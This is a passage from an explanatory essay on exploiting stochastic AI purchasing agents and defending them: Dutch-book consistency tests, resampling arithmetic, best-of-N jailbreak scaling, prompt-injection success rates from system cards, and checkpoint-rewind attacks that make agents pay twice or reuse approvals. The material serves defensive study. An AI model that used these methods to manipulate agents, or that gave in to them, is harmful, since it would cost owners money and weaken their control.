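These results assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable and that the simulator later meets the same agent it simulated. The paper acknowledges that the other party could supply fake source code or change the agent afterwards. The results also assume that the simulated side anticipates simulation and adjusts. An owner who does not suspect that anyone is probing a copy will not adjust, so cheaper queries simply make more searches worthwhile for the exploiter.

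## How owners can search their own agents for the same flaws

An owner who suspects that someone is probing its agent can probe the agent too. The company behind the purchasing agent has better copies than the exploiter does, because its copies include the real system prompt, tools and stored notes. It can search them for flaws before the agent makes its first deal, without live attempts or the risk of penalties. If it finds a flaw, it can fix it in every session at once.

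The fact that owners can search their own agents for the same flaws is probably the best reply to the idea that copies favor exploiters. Whether the reply succeeds depends on who pays for the search, who acts last, and whether an exploiter can profit enough from a single flaw that the owner missed.

### Who pays for the search

An owner's private knowledge can make its search very cheap. If the company knows its agent will only ever choose among three contracts, it can test each of the three possible swaps 12 times on a copy for $1.44. But suppliers can offer new contracts. If 50 are plausible, the company has to test all 1,225 pairs to rule out cycles, which costs $588 at 12 queries per pair. The exploiter in the earlier example spent only $163 because it could stop at the first cycle it found.

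A company that stands to lose $78 from 26 cycles has no reason to spend $588. A hundred companies with the same agent could share the cost for $5.88 each, and the model's provider is the obvious one to organize this. The provider can also retrain the model, while its customers can usually change only the instructions and software around it. But the provider doesn't lose the $78, and it can't see every customer's private context. Andrews cites a study by Wen in which giving models a role such as "economist" made their purchases substantially less consistent. A provider that tested the model only without a role would miss this kind of flaw.

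A single scoring rule, like the one described earlier, prevents cycles without any search, however many contracts suppliers bring.

### Who moves last

The exploiter can start searching after the owner has finished, as the attackers of the repaired Go programs did. But the owner can then repair the agent again, and the exploiter has to recover its costs before that happens. How quickly the agent is repaired can therefore matter more than who acts last. In the earlier example with two owners a day, the exploiter broke even on day 29. If the provider found and repaired the flaw after 14 days, the exploiter would be $31 short of breaking even.

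Repairs also don't reach everyone. A customer that has pinned an old snapshot keeps the old flaws, and nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

### Whether one flaw is enough

Filbry and colleagues point out that one flaw is enough in theory, because a bettor can raise the stakes. But the owner can limit the stakes. If the company capped each trading partner's stake at $1,000, an arbitrage profit of 0.0021 per unit would yield $2.10, and the exploiter would have to trade under many identities to earn more.

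A search helps the owner even if it misses some flaws. Suppose an agent has 20 flaws, the owner has a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, and the exploiter independently has a 50% chance of finding each one. The exploiter still has a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw that the owner missed, but the average number it can use falls from ten to one. If both sides search the same way, the exploiter does even worse, because it mostly finds flaws that the owner has already repaired.

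### Tests that need no correct answers

An owner can check whether its agent's forecasts or choices are consistent with one another, even though it usually can't check whether they are right. Andrews proposes testing consistency with *representation theorems*, under which behavior satisfies certain axioms if and only if some definite objective could explain it. The tester invents questions, collects the model's answers and calculates how badly they violate the axioms. The result can serve as a test score or a training penalty. Because the theorems hold in both directions, a model that passes has met every requirement the axioms place on those answers.

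For probabilities, the penalty is the arbitrage profit from the linear program described earlier. For purchases, Andrews uses a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Suppose an agent spends $10 a week on bolts and nuts:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a box of bolts | $2 | $1 |
| Price of a box of nuts | $1 | $2 |
| Agent buys | 4 bolts, 2 nuts | 2 bolts, 4 nuts |
| Cost of this purchase | $10 | $10 |
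| Cost of the other week's purchase | $8 | $8 |

Each week the agent spends $10 on one bundle, although the bundle it buys in the other week costs only $8 and would have left $2 to spend on more. No single set of preferences in which more is better can explain both choices. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each bundle when it costs $8, store it, and sell it to the agent for $10 the next week.

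To measure the violation, the tester counts a rejected bundle as evidence of a preference only if it cost at most some fraction e of the budget. The contradiction remains for any e above 0.8, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 out of 1, but the study used only two goods at a time, which makes violations harder to detect.

The third test, based on work by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could together explain an agent's investments. It can detect an agent whose probabilities and preferences are each coherent but don't match. Andrews found no published use of it on language models.

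Andrews also suggests having a second model invent new questions based on where the first one failed. In effect, the owner would run its own exploiter. The owner should try several wordings of each question, since a real exploiter can choose its wording.

### Training on forecasts

Training a model to forecast well can make it more coherent even if nobody rewards coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high reward more likely. The reward for each answer depended on whether it was correct and how well the stated confidence fitted the outcome, but not on whether it was consistent with answers to other questions.

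They then gave the model the ten consistency checks from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The average arbitrage score fell 15%, from 0.031 to 0.026. The main text gives the drop as 44%, but the detailed results don't support that figure. The score for "A and B" questions fell 75%, but the score for an event and its negation rose 46%, from 0.043 to 0.063, so an exploiter that tested with negations would have found the new model a better target than the old one.

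The final training run took about 1,000 hours on H100 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is $3,000, as much as an exploiter collects from 1,000 cycles of the purchasing agent. A provider with many customers could easily justify the expense, but a single customer probably couldn't.

Correcting a model's answers afterwards also tends to fix only the flaws the correction targets. The forecaster that Paleka and colleagues built became more consistent on the checks they corrected for, but its consistency on other checks and its accuracy didn't reliably improve. The correction also has to run again for every answer, and four rounds of it on negations can take 16 forecasts per question.

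### Training against a bettor

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained models directly against an exploiter. In the first experiment, four runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer factual questions under a penalty equal to the profit of the best possible bettor. The bettor could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement asked as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. Four control runs learned the facts without the penalty.

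On new statements, the typical profit from negations was 0.331 per unit staked in the control runs and 0.003 in the runs with the bettor. But two of the four runs with the bettor collapsed, and their accuracy on simple chains of reasoning fell to chance. Collapsed models either gave every statement a probability of about 50% or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but factually wrong, both of which are easy ways to avoid a Dutch book.

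The second experiment added a calibration term, which penalized the model when its probabilities for statements of known truth were far from 1 or 0 as appropriate. This time eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, and accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for the controls. A later experiment used the calibration term without the bettor:

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from the two question formats (mean) |
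|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Calibration alone more than halved the profit from negations, but only the bettor reduced the profit from asking in two formats. Whether calibration prevented the collapses is less certain, because Dragonevskiy also began saving the best version from each run. The second experiment also used a weaker bettor penalty, but four more runs at the original strength did equally well.

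The most worrying result for an owner comes from Phi-3.5, a model from another family. Training reduced the median profit from its negations to almost zero but the mean only from 0.221 to 0.076, so an exploiter with a copy could still find very profitable statements. Rewording helped the exploiter less. With a phrase for "not" that never appeared in training, the typical profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the controls.

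Dragonevskiy also tested a version of Andrews's second model, in which a small network divided its bets between four real Dutch books and four decoys without being told which were which. The network learned to put 75% of its money on the real ones, up from about half. Training against this network worked about as well on negations as training against the perfect bettor.

All these models were small. With a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, one run in four collapsed at the original settings. None of the four exploratory runs with other settings collapsed. This suggests that larger models need retuning, but four runs are too few to show how reliable the method is.

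### Why no owner can check everything

An owner can quickly check small groups of linked answers, but a model can pass all of those checks and still be open to a Dutch book. Suppose a shipment will arrive in exactly one of four weeks, and the agent gives each week a probability of 0.3. Any three add up to 0.9, so checking three or fewer answers at a time reveals no inconsistency. An exploiter can still sell the agent four tickets, one for each week, for a total of $1.20, when only the ticket for the arrival week pays $1.

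Larger checks soon become impractical, because fifty independent yes-or-no facts can combine in about 10¹⁵ ways and a table of atoms would need a column for each. Computer scientists call the general problem *probabilistic satisfiability*. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) notes that it is equivalent to checking de Finetti's coherence and that Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved it *NP-complete* in 1988. A proof of coherence can therefore be short and quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

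*Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) gives a simple reason why checking coherence is hard. If the agent assigns every statement a probability of 1, checking coherence means finding out whether all the statements can be true together, which is a standard NP-complete problem. According to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*, when the agent can assign any probabilities, the check remains hard even if every statement has the two-part form "this or that".

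The exploiter faces the same difficulty, because it has to know that its bets win in every possible case. It will therefore mostly use small sets of bets, which the owner can also check. The owner's greater problem is that the exploiter chooses the statements and has an unlimited number to choose from.

### Safe from traders with limited time

A more achievable aim is to be safe from exploiters with limited computing time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied a reasoner that sets prices on logical and mathematical statements and revises them daily. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is a program that chooses each day's trades within a time limit that grows polynomially with the number of days. It counts as exploiting the reasoner if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues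 proved that an algorithm can set prices that no such trader can exploit.

Each day, the algorithm combines the trades of a growing list of traders, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trades can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, so their total gain stays below $1. A single trader can win far more, because its weight in the combination is small. The inequalities in the proof imply that trader number k, with a budget of b dollars, wins less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader with a budget of $10, that limit is $3.2 billion.

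The guarantee would therefore still hold if an exploiter took $1 million from a company and then stopped. The prices become fully coherent only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and prove that no program can calculate in advance how long the reasoner will take to become confident of each provable statement.

### Coherent but wrong

A perfectly coherent agent can still lose money. Suppose the shipment has a 50% chance of arriving. An agent with quotients of 0.6 for arrival and 0.6 for non-arrival loses 20 cents on the pair of tickets. An agent with quotients of 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent, but a supplier that knows the real chance can sell it the arrival ticket for 90 cents and gain an average of 40 cents. The coherent agent's owner therefore loses twice as much on average, although the supplier isn't an exploiter in the strict sense.

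Training that makes a model coherent by making it overconfident could therefore leave its owner worse off. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was nearly certain of most of its answers even before this training, so its low incoherence was partly due to overconfidence. An owner who tests only for coherence can't tell whether a model's low incoherence comes from overconfidence.

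The same is true of preferences. Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. A purchasing agent that always ranked the most expensive contract first would pass every test for cyclic preferences.

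## Repeating an offer until the agent accepts

A single scoring rule keeps the purchasing agent out of a cycle only if every session applies the rule correctly. Suppose the rule ranks contract C above B and B above A. The exploiter gives the agent free swaps from A to B and from B to C, then asks for $100 to take C back and return A. The agent refuses in 99 sessions out of 100, but in one its sampled reasoning goes wrong and it accepts. The company then has contract A again and has lost $100, even though its agent almost always ranks the contracts the same way.

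The exploiter can reach that one session just by *resampling*, which means putting the same question or offer to a stochastic agent repeatedly to get a different answer.

### Asking a copy and asking the deployed agent

Resampling a copy lets the exploiter estimate how often the agent accepts an offer. Offering a copy the $100 swap 1,000 times costs $40 and yields about ten acceptances, none of them binding. An acceptance by the copy also doesn't guarantee one by the deployed agent, which samples its responses independently. The copy is more useful for comparing offers. Testing 20 wordings 100 times each costs $80. If this turns up a wording that works 5% of the time, the exploiter needs an average of 20 live attempts per acceptance instead of 100.

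The exploiter can get a binding deal by resampling the deployed agent. Each refusal costs the exploiter 20 cents. The company also pays a little, because its agent has to read the offer. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reading 5,000 tokens and writing 1,000 costs 8 cents with Fable 5.2. One acceptance costs the company the full $100, however many refusals came before it.

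Repeating an offer works only if later sessions have no record of the refusals. If the company kept notes on them, the agent would see in the 40th session that it had already refused the same swap 39 times, which is a good reason to refuse again or alert a manager. The exploiter may be able to start a fresh session just by sending a new email, without any control over the company's software.

### How attempts add up

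If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

**P(at least one acceptance in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

With p at 1%, the exploiter has a 9.6% chance of success within ten attempts, 63% within 100 and 95% within 299. On average, it needs 1/p = 100 attempts, which cost t/p = $20, so it keeps about $80 of the $100.

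If the exploiter gives up after n attempts, its average profit is

**profit = [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × (g − t/p)**

Repeating the offer increases the first factor, but only the second determines whether the exploiter gains or loses. Repetition is worthwhile if p exceeds t/g, which is 0.2% in this example, or one session in 500. If the exploiter asked only $1 for the last swap, it would spend $20 to earn $1.

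Repeating an offer works only if the attempts are independent, but some models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, nearly always repeat their answers. Resending the same offer to such an agent achieves little, so the exploiter has to change the offer, and some offers will work much better than others.

### When some offers are easier than others

A *beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe probabilities that vary. It has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β). The smaller α is, the more offers have almost no chance of success. If each offer has its own p from this distribution, the average chance that n attempts at one offer all fail is

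**Γ(α + β) Γ(β + n) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + n)] ≈ C × n^(−α)**

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C is the constant Γ(α + β)/Γ(β). With α = 1 and β = 99, the formula reduces to 99/(99 + n). In each column below, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

| Attempts at one offer | Every offer at 1% | α = 1, β = 99 | α = 0.1, β = 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
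| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| Needed for 95% | 299 | 1,881 | About 100 trillion |

A test with one attempt per offer can't distinguish these cases, and even ten attempts would barely do so. In the last column, a few easy offers account for most of the 1% success rate, and half of the offers would succeed less than once in 15,000 attempts.

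The amount of variation also determines when the exploiter should stop. After n refusals, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + n), which falls as n grows because an offer that keeps failing is probably a bad one. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, this chance falls to the break-even level of 0.2% after 40 refusals. With α = 1 and β = 99, it takes 400 refusals. An exploiter facing wide variation therefore does better to try a new offer, or a new company, than to keep repeating the old one.

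Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on models solving mathematics problems and on attempts to make models answer harmful requests. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula for a fixed p predicts. The average failure rate across all of them usually fell more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when enough problems or requests have success rates close to zero. The model Llama 3 8B was an exception because every harmful request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very difficult requests to slow the fall in the average.

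If the distribution fits, a short test can predict the results of a longer campaign. Setting C × n^(−α) equal to 5% and solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimated α and β from 200 samples and predicted 466 attempts for Llama 3.1 8B; the true number was 484. The prediction was good, but the campaign it covered was less than three times as long as the test.

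### Success rates in developers' own tests

The best published figures on repeated attempts concern *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. Developers report these figures in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a new model. In the tests behind the table, each attempt is generally a different attack, not a repeat of the same text. The last column shows what the success rate would have been if every attempt had the same chance of succeeding.

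| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | With a constant chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 5.8% |

The Opus 4.5 figures, from 2025, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also gives an attack success rate of 33.6% after ten attempts. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, a technology news site, which reported that the model withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment. The other two rows come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September). The tests differ, so the rows aren't a ranking of the models, but in every row repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would have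 if each attempt had the same chance of success.

Newer models resist much better. Fable 5.1 gave in to 0.1% of single attempts, and attackers succeeded 0.7% of the time within ten attempts and 1.0% within 15. These rates are about what we would expect if every attempt had the same chance of success, but only five of 7,124 attempts succeeded, too few to reveal much variation in that chance.

The September card also gives results for an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in practically all 40 scenarios, but it did so in 27. Some of the variation in its chances may come from a safety filter, which had sent more than half of the answered requests to an older model. A stronger attacker, which had trained for longer on more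 varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once in every scenario. Scanning the incoming text for injections cut its success rate by about four fifths, to 18.21%, but with 200 attempts per scenario it still succeeded at least once in all 40.

Few developers publish figures showing how attack success rises with the number of attempts. Of the four VentureBeat compared in spring 2026, only Anthropic did. OpenAI's tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol an average attack success rate of 3.77% per attempt, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. The average isn't enough to predict the result of 100 attempts either. If every attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 98%, but attackers reached only 63% against Opus 4.5, which had a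 higher rate per attempt.

### Forecasting rare acceptances

An owner that has never seen its agent accept a terrible offer can't be sure that it never will. The programmer Willison (2026) made this point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, noting that someone more sophisticated might still get through. Even if further attempts are of the same kind, 6,000 failures rule out only a success rate above about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success.

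*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting rare behavior from a short test. The method measures the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behavior, rather than only recording whether it does. It then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries. If p is the highest probability among n queries, the method assumes that −ln p falls as a power of n.

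For the purchasing agent, suppose the owner writes 1,000 bad offers and finds that the best 1% of them have at least a 0.1% chance of acceptance and the best 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. If p is the chance of acceptance, −ln p falls by a third between these points, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of offers, the best of 10,000 offers will have a 4.6% chance of acceptance and the best of 100,000 will have a 13% chance.

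Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, and their predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. They also found that the total risk can be high even when each query rarely works, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i succeeds.

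Their test queries and deployment queries came from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not learn from failures. An exploiter that improves its offers on a copy breaks both assumptions, so the owner's forecast would probably be too low. Making the forecast by putting each of the 1,000 offers to a copy 100 times would also cost $4,000 at 4 cents a query. That expense makes sense for a provider but not for a company worried about losing $100.

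### From malicious instructions to bad trades

Prompt injection is a different failure from accepting a bad trade. An agent can learn to ignore instructions in a supplier's document because the supplier has no authority over it, but it still has to consider the supplier's offers because judging them is its job. Fable 5.1's low prompt injection rates are therefore only weak evidence that it would rarely accept a bad swap. Some scenarios in the benchmark involved unintended financial transactions, but an agent that pays because a hidden instruction tricked it hasn't misjudged a price.

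The test conditions also favored the attackers. Anthropic notes that the automated attacker could practice on the same scenarios it was tested on, whereas real attackers usually don't know their target's setup and risk detection with each attempt. An exploiter with a good copy would be closer to the test conditions but would still risk detection.

The arithmetic applies to any offer. Bad trades probably vary in how easily they succeed, as injections do, but an owner has to measure p for bad trades directly.

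### Limits, charges and binding answers

A rate limit caps A, the number of live attempts. If the company accepts only ten offers from each supplier, the exploiter has a 9.6% chance of success per identity and an average profit of $7.65. The exploiter can continue under new names, so the limit deters it only if each identity costs more than $7.65. That cost would enter the formula through F. A limit at one company also doesn't stop an exploiter from approaching 1,000 companies once each. With a 1% chance of acceptance at each company, it would get ten acceptances on average for $200, or $20 each, as before.

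Checking the log of refusals also raises F. If each attempt carried a 1-in-5,000 chance of a $5,000 penalty, its expected cost would rise from $0.20 to $1.20, which is more than the $1 an attempt earns on average.

Charging for each offer raises t. In the example, a charge of 80 cents is enough to remove the profit. A supplier whose offers succeed one time in five would pay $4 per deal, while the exploiter would pay $80. A charge is therefore more attractive than a rate limit, and it works just as well against an exploiter that spreads its offers over many companies, provided they all charge. But the charge has to rise with the size of the possible loss and with the exploiter's success rate. If the exploiter's wording works 5% of the time, the company would need to charge $4.80, and for a $10,000 loss at a 1% success rate it would need to charge $99.80. Refunding the charge for reasonable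 offers would be easier on honest suppliers, but they would have to trust the company not to call their offers unreasonable and keep the money.

If the agent gives one binding answer per offer, A falls to a single attempt, so the exploiter has a 1% chance and then needs a different offer. The rule achieves almost nothing if changing a few words or taking a cent off the price makes an offer different. The company's software could instead keep a list of refused swaps and reject any new version that isn't at least 5% cheaper. The exploiter can still ask for $100, then $95, then $90.25, but after 32 refusals the price is too low to justify another attempt. If each attempt still works 1% of the time, the exploiter's average profit falls from $80 to about $9.

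The list can be stored outside the agent, so this works even if every session is memoryless. The company can also use a secret key to fix the agent's answer to each offer without a list. Either way, the company has to decide which offers count as the same, and if its definition is broad, the agent may turn away a supplier that comes back with a better warranty at the same price.

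## How cryptography protects a party that can be reset

An exploiter can reset the purchasing agent by emailing it again to start a fresh session, much as a thief can reset a smart card by disconnecting the power, since ordinary cards have no power supply of their own. Cryptographers have studied since 1999 what a device can keep secret when an attacker can reset it. They found ways to protect a secret key however often the device is reset, but those methods do much less for an agent that has to reveal its choices in order to trade.

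### Proving a secret without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues explain the formal definition in *Simultaneous Resettability from One-Way Functions*. For every strategy the verifier might use, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that can produce conversations that look just like the real ones while knowing only the statement. The verifier learns nothing else from the real conversation because it could have produced such a conversation itself.

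Claus Schnorr's identification protocol, designed for smart cards, shows the idea in small numbers. The card holds a secret, 7, and publishes 2⁷ modulo 23 (the remainder after dividing by 23), which is 13. Anyone could find this secret by trying every exponent, but real systems use numbers far too large for that. To identify itself, the card goes through three steps with the verifier:

1. The card picks a random coin, say 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
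2. The verifier sends a random challenge, say 2.
3. The card responds with the coin plus the challenge times the secret, modulo 11. Here 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, so it sends 6.

The verifier checks that 2⁶ equals 8 × 13² modulo 23. Both sides are 18, so it accepts. The response doesn't give the secret away, because any secret from 0 to 10 would produce a 6 with a suitable coin. A simulator can also produce this conversation without the secret by choosing the challenge 2 and the response 6 first, then working out that the opening message must be 8. (This argument covers only verifiers that choose their challenges at random, so it falls short of full zero-knowledge.)

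### One coin, two challenges

Suppose a thief acts as the verifier and resets the card after its first response. The card starts again with the same coin, and the thief sends a different challenge.

| | Coin | Challenge | Response, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, so 6 |
| After the reset | 3 | 5 | 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, so 5 |

Subtracting one response from the other removes the coin:

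**(5 − 2) × secret = 5 − 6 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11**

The only number from 0 to 10 that gives 10 modulo 11 when multiplied by 3 is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. The thief now has the secret and can impersonate the card. If the card had drawn a new random number, the thief would have had two equations with three unknowns.

Better arithmetic would not have protected the card, because Schnorr's protocol is a *proof of knowledge*, which shows that the prover has the secret and not merely that a secret exists. Cryptographers say a prover "has" a secret if there is an extractor, an efficient program that can get the secret out of the prover by running and rewinding it. Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues point out in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* that an attacker who can reset the card can run the extractor. Under this definition,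 a proof of knowledge can be zero-knowledge despite resets only if anyone could have computed the secret from public information.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues got around this in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications* (2001) by changing the definition of a proof of knowledge. Their extractor receives the prover's program, while an attacker can only send the prover messages and reset it. The extractor can therefore recover the prover's secret even though the attacker can't, which allowed them to build proofs of knowledge that stay zero-knowledge under resets.

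### Making the other side commit first

In *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000) asked whether a prover could use the same random coins in many conversations and still reveal nothing. In their definition, the prover draws its coins once. The attacker may then restart it any reasonable number of times with the same secret and coins, and choose each message based on everything it has seen so far. The proof is *resettable zero-knowledge* if a simulator that knows only the statement can reproduce everything the attacker sees.

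All the zero-knowledge protocols known at the time failed this test. In one example, the prover shows that it can color the points of a network with three colors so that no two linked points match. It shuffles the colors at random, seals each point's color in a digital envelope, and lets the verifier open the envelopes of two linked points. The verifier normally sees only two different colors, because the prover reshuffles each time. But if a reset makes the prover reuse the same coins, the shuffle stays the same, and the verifier can open a different pair after each reset until it has the whole coloring.

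The repair has two parts. First, the verifier *commits* to its questions before the prover sends anything that depends on its coins. The commitment hides the questions from the prover and prevents the verifier from changing them later. Second, instead of using its coins directly, the prover calculates new ones from a secret key and the verifier's commitment. It does this with a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

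Bellare and colleagues apply this repair to Schnorr-type identification. Suppose the card's function turns the envelope containing challenge 2 into coin 3, and another envelope containing challenge 5 into coin 9. The responses are 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, or 6 modulo 11, and 9 + 5 × 7 = 44, or 0 modulo 11. The coins no longer cancel, so a thief who subtracts the responses and divides by the difference between the challenges gets 9 instead of the secret, 7. Sending the first envelope again only repeats a conversation the thief already has. A reset therefore gives the thief no more than an ordinary new conversation would.

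In the coloring protocol, the prover shuffles before the verifier chooses a pair, so with a pseudorandom function alone, the prover would use the same shuffle whichever pair the verifier chose. The verifier therefore commits to its choice first, but it can still refuse to reveal that choice. Because of this, Canetti and colleagues could prove only a weaker property for their shortest protocol, which is that the verifier can't tell which of several possible secrets the prover is using. They achieved full resettable zero-knowledge with a longer protocol, and with a short one for verifiers that had registered a public key in advance.

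Identification turned out to be easier to protect against resets than zero-knowledge. In Bellare and colleagues' simplest design, the verifier sends a random challenge and the card signs it digitally. Someone who resets the card can collect as many signatures as they like, but these help only if the verifier later sends a challenge that the card has already signed. With a million possible challenges and 1,000 collected signatures, that chance is about 0.1%, and real challenges are long enough to make it negligible. The signing method must not use random numbers or keep a changing state, because a reset would repeat them.

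### Resetting the party that asks the questions

The verifier also needs protection if the prover can reset it. In the Schnorr example, a cheat without the secret could send any opening message, see that the challenge is 2, and reset the verifier. Knowing that the challenge will be 2 again, the cheat can work backwards as the simulator does, choosing the response 6 and then calculating the opening message 8 that makes it pass the check.

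A protocol has *resettable soundness* if a prover that can reset the verifier still can't make it accept a false statement. Barak and colleagues showed how to achieve this together with zero-knowledge. The verifier can calculate its challenge from a secret key and the conversation so far, so a new opening message brings a new challenge. The number of possible challenges must also be very large. With only 11, a cheating prover that guessed the challenge would succeed one time in 11. As with repeated offers, resetting the verifier to get 11 attempts would raise its chance of success to 65%.

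Later work covered more than proofs. Goyal and Sahai's *Resettably Secure Computation* showed that two parties can jointly calculate any efficiently computable function of their private inputs even if one can reset the other. Goyal and Maji's *Stateless Cryptographic Protocols* allowed every party to be resettable. It first claimed to cover all such functions, but a corrected version excludes those whose output can look much more random than the input.

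Goyal and Maji were mainly interested in stateless parties, which calculate each message from the one they have just received. A simple conversion makes a party that is safe under resets stateless. Canetti and colleagues describe a version in which every message carries the full conversation so far. The stateless party recalculates its own earlier messages and stops if any have been altered.

Anthropic's interface, by contrast, accepts earlier replies that the model never wrote. A sampled model can't check a reply by generating it again, because it would probably word it differently. An owner could instead have its software sign each reply and reject any history with a missing or invalid signature. That would stop an exploiter from inventing past promises from the purchasing agent, but not from sending back a genuine but shortened history.

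### Snapshots that repeat random numbers

Reused random numbers have caused real security failures. A virtual machine is a simulated computer whose complete state, including memory, can be saved as a snapshot and restored later. Ristenpart and Yilek, in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, found that programs restored from a snapshot could use the same random numbers twice.

In tests of 2009-era browsers, Firefox created the same secret for two different websites every time it started from the same snapshot, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to add new randomness. The owner of the first website could have used that secret to decrypt the user's traffic with the second. The Apache web server was at greater risk because its long-term signing key was exposed. Apache mixed the time and its process ID into its random numbers, but both could be the same after a restart from the snapshot.

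The server signed with a method called DSA. To sign a message represented by the number h, it draws a one-time number k and calculates s so that

**k × s = h + r × x**

Here x is the secret key, r depends only on k, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Two signatures with the same k have the same r, so subtracting one equation from the other gives k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂), which is enough to compute x. Ristenpart and Yilek restored the server five times in each setup and compared all ten pairs of restarts. With the virtualization program VirtualBox, every pair contained signatures that would have revealed the key. With VMware, zero to six of the ten pairs did, depending on the setup.

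One remedy is to calculate the one-time number k from the private key and the message instead of drawing it at random, as Pornin (2013) specifies in *RFC 6979*. Signing the same message again then produces the same signature. A different message gets a different k, which nobody without the key can predict. Ristenpart and Yilek propose a similar remedy for other uses of randomness, in which the random number is first mixed with the message and other inputs. This does no harm if the random number is good, and if a snapshot repeats it, different messages still produce different values.

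### AI agents restored from a checkpoint

AI agents have run into the opposite problem, failing to repeat a number that should stay the same. Many agent programs save checkpoints so they can go back and retry after an error. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob with a reference number it made up. The agent then contacts a service to confirm receipt, but Bob controls the service and makes it return a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent pays again with a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a new transaction.

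Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one. In a second attack, an employee obtained a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, rewound the agent, and used the approval again for another customer. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed every time when the server kept a list of used approvals.

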